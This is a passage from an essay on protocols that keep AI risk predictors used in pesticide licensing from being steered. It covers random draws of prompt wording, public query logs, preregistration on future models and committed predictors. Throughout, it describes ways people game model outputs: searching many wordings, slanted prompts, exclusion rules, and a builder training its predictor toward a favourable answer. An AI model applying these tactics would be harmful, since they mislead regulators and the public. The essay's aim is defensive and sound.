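A mailing-list post about the project, also titled *Million Dollar Curve*, objects that a serious attacker could cheaply rig the last lotteries on the list. Someone who knows the earlier results and controls the last one can try different values until one gives the outcome they want. The NIST design reduces this risk by letting several beacons commit to their numbers before combining them.

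Finally, the regulator has to commit to a way of combining the answers. Suppose the draw picks five wordings and the predictor returns 1.2%, 1.5%, 1.8%, 3.5% and 7.0%:

| Rule | Combined answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0% | Refuse |
| Average in log-odds | 2.4% | Refuse |
| Median | 1.8% | License |
| Majority vote on the limit | Three of five below 2% | License |

All four rules are defensible, so an official who could choose one after the draw would be choosing the decision.

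Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared such rules for language models that grade texts. Each model received its instructions in five wordings that human annotators considered highly equivalent. On one dataset, the correlation with human grades was 0.47 for the most common grade, 0.54 for the average, and 0.63 for a rule that required more than half the wordings to agree. The majority rule did best on all three datasets with human grades, but it discards cases without a majority, and those may be the hardest. When models graded on a scale instead of answering yes or no, only 59% of cases had a majority, so a regulator using this rule might often have no answer.

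Drawing the wording at random removes most of the gain from searching for one. In the earlier example, a program that tried 200 wordings had a 43% chance of getting an answer below 2%. A single random wording has about a 0.3% chance, and the average answer over 25 random wordings has practically none. A random draw can't remove an error that all the wordings share, and it doesn't affect the choice of question or the evidence in x.

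The regulator should also publish the individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that a model's answers to equivalent wordings are better understood as a distribution than as a single result. An average of 3% is less informative if the answers range from 0.5% to 15% than if they are all close to 3%.

### Query logs and opposing questions

A public log records every query to the predictor, along with the answer. If each entry contains a hash of the previous one, the operator can't delete an entry without changing all the later hashes. A manufacturer that tried 200 wordings through the service then couldn't present the lowest answer as the only one it received.

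A log misses queries to a private copy of the predictor, and a consultant could ask on the manufacturer's behalf under another name. The regulator would do better to make private queries useless than to try to record them all. If the regulator averages over all 625 wordings, a manufacturer that has privately asked them all can't use the results to choose among them. It could still use what it learned from them to adjust the blanks and the evidence.

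An opposing party can ask about things that the regulator forgot. Suppose an environmental group may add ten questions to each application. If it knows that the compound turns into a more mobile chemical, it can ask about that chemical. Allowing these questions closes many gaps in the regulator's choice of questions, but the group can also use them to steer the result. It could ask what happens if farmers ignore the label, and get an answer of 11%. With ten questions about sandy soils and record rainfall, it would probably find other high answers. The regulator could let the group add harms and sites that the statute covers, but no conditions, and apply the 2% limit to the total. The group should also have to register its questions before it sees any answers.

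### Registering the procedure before the model exists

In these arrangements the predictor may already exist, so somebody may have practised on it. Under a protocol that Thomas and colleagues published in June 2026, researchers develop a procedure on current models and register it, together with a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the procedure on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can have practised on that model.

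They tested the idea on the peer-review and calorie tasks described earlier, using 20 models from four companies and 11 configurations that differed in prompt, sampling settings and whether the model received items singly or in batches of ten. They slanted some prompts, for example by calling the second day a follow-up day, on which healthier substitutions could mean fewer calories. A configuration "hacked" a model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the calorie comparisons.

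Most hacks failed on the next model: 17 of 23 in the peer-review task, 32 of 44 in the calorie task, and 6 of 7 in the preregistered run. Thomas and colleagues registered that run on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later.

A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model. Waiting without registering would offer much less protection, since four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack. The protocol also didn't hide real effects. When the team resampled the calorie data so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

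### How many of the hacks were luck

A hack that succeeds by luck will usually fail on the next model, whether or not the protocol is good. In the calorie task, the 53% bar is only three points above the true value. With 100 comparisons, the score of a model that guessed at random would have a standard error of five points, so it would reach the bar about 31% of the time. A model that judged 80% of the pairs correctly and made random errors on the rest would still reach it about 22% of the time.

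In this task, 24% of the usable results reached the bar, and configurations that had hacked one model reached it barely more often on the next. Unbiased errors alone would produce roughly the same figures. Only two of the 184 usable results reached 59%, the level at which Thomas and colleagues say a conventional test would be significant, whereas random guessing would have produced about eight.

Two of the configurations should give the same answers, which allows a further check. They use the same prompt and a temperature of zero, at which the model should always take the most likely token. They differ only in top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens and so should have no effect. Yet their results in the calorie task differed by two points on average, and five of the seven hacks with the low top-p setting worked on the next model, compared with none of the five with the usual setting. Chance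 is the most likely explanation for these differences.

Other studies have found similar noise. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), models gave different answers to two equivalent wordings 7.0% of the time and to two identical requests 4.2% of the time. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the best-scoring prompt often changes with the test conditions, especially when the test is small.

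Some hacks look more genuine. A prompt with a few labelled examples reached the 53% bar on eight models, and in five of those cases it also worked on the next model. A dishonest researcher would want to register a prompt like that. Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who registered either the configuration with the highest result on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of these hacks.

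The peer-review task provides better evidence for the protocol. Nine of its results were 5% or higher, including results of 11% to 13% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of those nine configurations reached 3% on the next model. A fall from 13 reviews to none is hard to explain by chance, so at least some strong biases are specific to one model. The protocol would therefore help a regulator against a manufacturer that exploits one predictor's peculiarities, but it would help less against a wording that biases most predictors in the same direction.

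### What the rule for eligible models leaves open

Claude Sonnet 4.6's high results came from prompts with ten reviews each. Such prompts had already worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and mostly on Claude Opus 4.6. If a researcher had made only Anthropic's models eligible, four of the eight hacks on them in this task would have carried over. Readers could at least see that restriction in the registration.

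Exclusion rules are a less obvious way to steer the result. Thomas and colleagues discard a model if more than half of its outputs are invalid, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced no usable results in either task. A researcher who knew that one company's models often fail to produce a certain output format could exclude them by requiring that format.

Their own registration didn't cover every choice. The figure of six out of seven counts hacks on GPT 5.4, which came out shortly before the registration and wasn't on its list of pilot models. The choice of model makes little difference here, because all five hacks on the preceding model, GPT 5.3 Chat, also failed on Grok 4.20.

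The pesticide case has a more serious gap, because a builder could train its next predictor to give a favourable answer about a valuable pesticide, whereas an AI company has little reason to train its next chat model to support a stranger's calorie study. If the manufacturer registers its query and the builder commits to its predictor at different times, whoever goes second can tailor their choice to the other's.

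The builder can avoid both problems by publishing only a hash of its predictor until the manufacturer has filed. But the builder can still run the predictor and could tell the manufacturer the results. Once the predictor is public, the next applicant can practise on it, so the regulator would need new predictors for each batch of applications. These would probably appear less often than chat models, so applicants could wait months instead of ten days.

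A manufacturer could also register many procedures in private and reveal only the one that worked. If each had a 27% chance of working, as in the calorie task, and the chances were independent, seven registrations would give the manufacturer an 89% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues note that this problem affects all preregistration. The registration service AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and OSF, another service, makes registrations public after a time.

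### The price of fixing things early

Even small registered experiments don't always go as planned. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) registered a $1.00 spending limit for one experiment with language models, but the limit was checked only before each 30-step run. The researchers published an amendment that halved one part of the experiment, dropped another, and set a $1.75 limit to check before every call. A separate run stopped after 179 of about 2,484 planned calls because an account shared with other projects reached its spending limit. The researchers released those replies but didn't analyse them.

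A regulator will sometimes need to add questions too. If inspectors find a dangerous breakdown product that the registered template doesn't mention, it would be absurd to license the pesticide just because nobody had registered the right question. But a regulator that may add questions whenever it likes can keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. It could instead publish its reason for each new question, write the question in the form of the template, and report the original answer as well.

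A bad wording fixed in advance can do more damage than steering. A steered query affects one application, but a registered wording that halves the predicted risk affects every application, and the makers of dangerous compounds will soon notice. Drawing wordings at random protects against an error in one of them, but not against a mistake in the definition, such as a limit on the yearly average where the law limits every sample. Such a mistake has to be corrected, and the regulator could apply the correction only to later applications so that it doesn't become another way to steer.

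### The regress objection

A critic could say that this only moves the problem, because whoever chooses the template, the averaging rule and the source of randomness may choose them for their effect. A rule for choosing those rules would need another rule, and so on. This is a well-known problem in cryptography, where there are so many plausible ways to derive a curve's constants that a saboteur could search them for one that produces a very rare weakness.

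The objection is right that someone has to choose the rule. However, a person who chooses it before knowing the questions has less control over any one answer. They can choose a rule that tends to give low answers, but they can't fit it to the errors in a particular answer.

Suppose there are twenty defensible rules. As with the twenty predictors earlier, their answers for the 3% pesticide differ from the honest answer by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds. Most of the error varies from question to question, but each rule also has a general tilt, with a standard deviation of 0.1, that moves all its answers up or down.

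| How the rule is picked | Typical answer | Chance of an answer below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| By the manufacturer, after it sees the answers | 1.4% | 96% |
| By the manufacturer, knowing only the tilts | 2.5% | 28% |
| At random | 3.0% | 15% |

The manufacturer still gains something by choosing early but loses most of its control. A general bias is also easier to detect, because anyone can apply all twenty rules to old pesticides and see which gives unusually low answers.

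This reply is weaker for a company that plans to apply for fifty similar licences, because the company gains from a tilt every time and may know its products well enough to predict some of the other errors. Fixing a rule early therefore gives little protection if whoever chooses it already knows which questions will come up. The regulator should choose the rules itself, before it knows which products they will affect.

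### The pesticide under a full protocol

Combined, these measures could work as follows:

1. The regulator publishes the template, the 2% limit, the source of randomness and the rules for averaging and amendments. The event covers all twelve sites.
2. Three builders publish hashes of their predictors and settings. The regulator gives the predictors equal weight.
3. The manufacturer fills in the blanks and files its evidence, which enters x as a record of what the manufacturer reported.
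4. An environmental group may add harms that the statute covers.
5. The builders open their predictors. A random number, published at a time that the regulator named in advance, selects 25 wordings and the seeds.
6. Each predictor answers all 25 wordings. The regulator averages the answers, compares the result with 2% and publishes everything.

If the three predictors average 1.2%, 2.8% and 5.0%, the combined answer is 3% and the regulator refuses the licence. The 75 answers cost less than $5, including proofs. If wording errors are as small as in the search example, a different draw would typically change the result by about 0.1 percentage points.

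| Way of steering | What limits it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a wording | Template and random draw | Errors that all the wordings share |
| Asking about part of the event | The regulator's own query | The area, crop and dose in the blanks |
| Leaving out a harm | The group's added questions | Harms that only the manufacturer knows about |
| Choosing a model or seed | Fixed weights and the public draw | Who gets onto the list of predictors |
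| Practising in private | Predictors that stay closed until the manufacturer files | A builder that shares its answers |

Results for compounds close to the limit still depend partly on luck. If a compound's honest risk is 2.05%, there is about a one in five chance that the draw brings its answer below 2%. The first draw therefore has to stand if the manufacturer reapplies, as with a random choice of model.

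The protocol also does little about evidence that the manufacturer selected before applying. A manufacturer could repeat its field trial until it had two clean results and report only those. Unless the predictor allows for missing trials, it will then return about 1.7% under every wording, although the risk should still be 6%, as with the single clean trial earlier. To prevent this, the regulator would have to make manufacturers register each field trial before it starts and report the result whether or not the wells stay clean.
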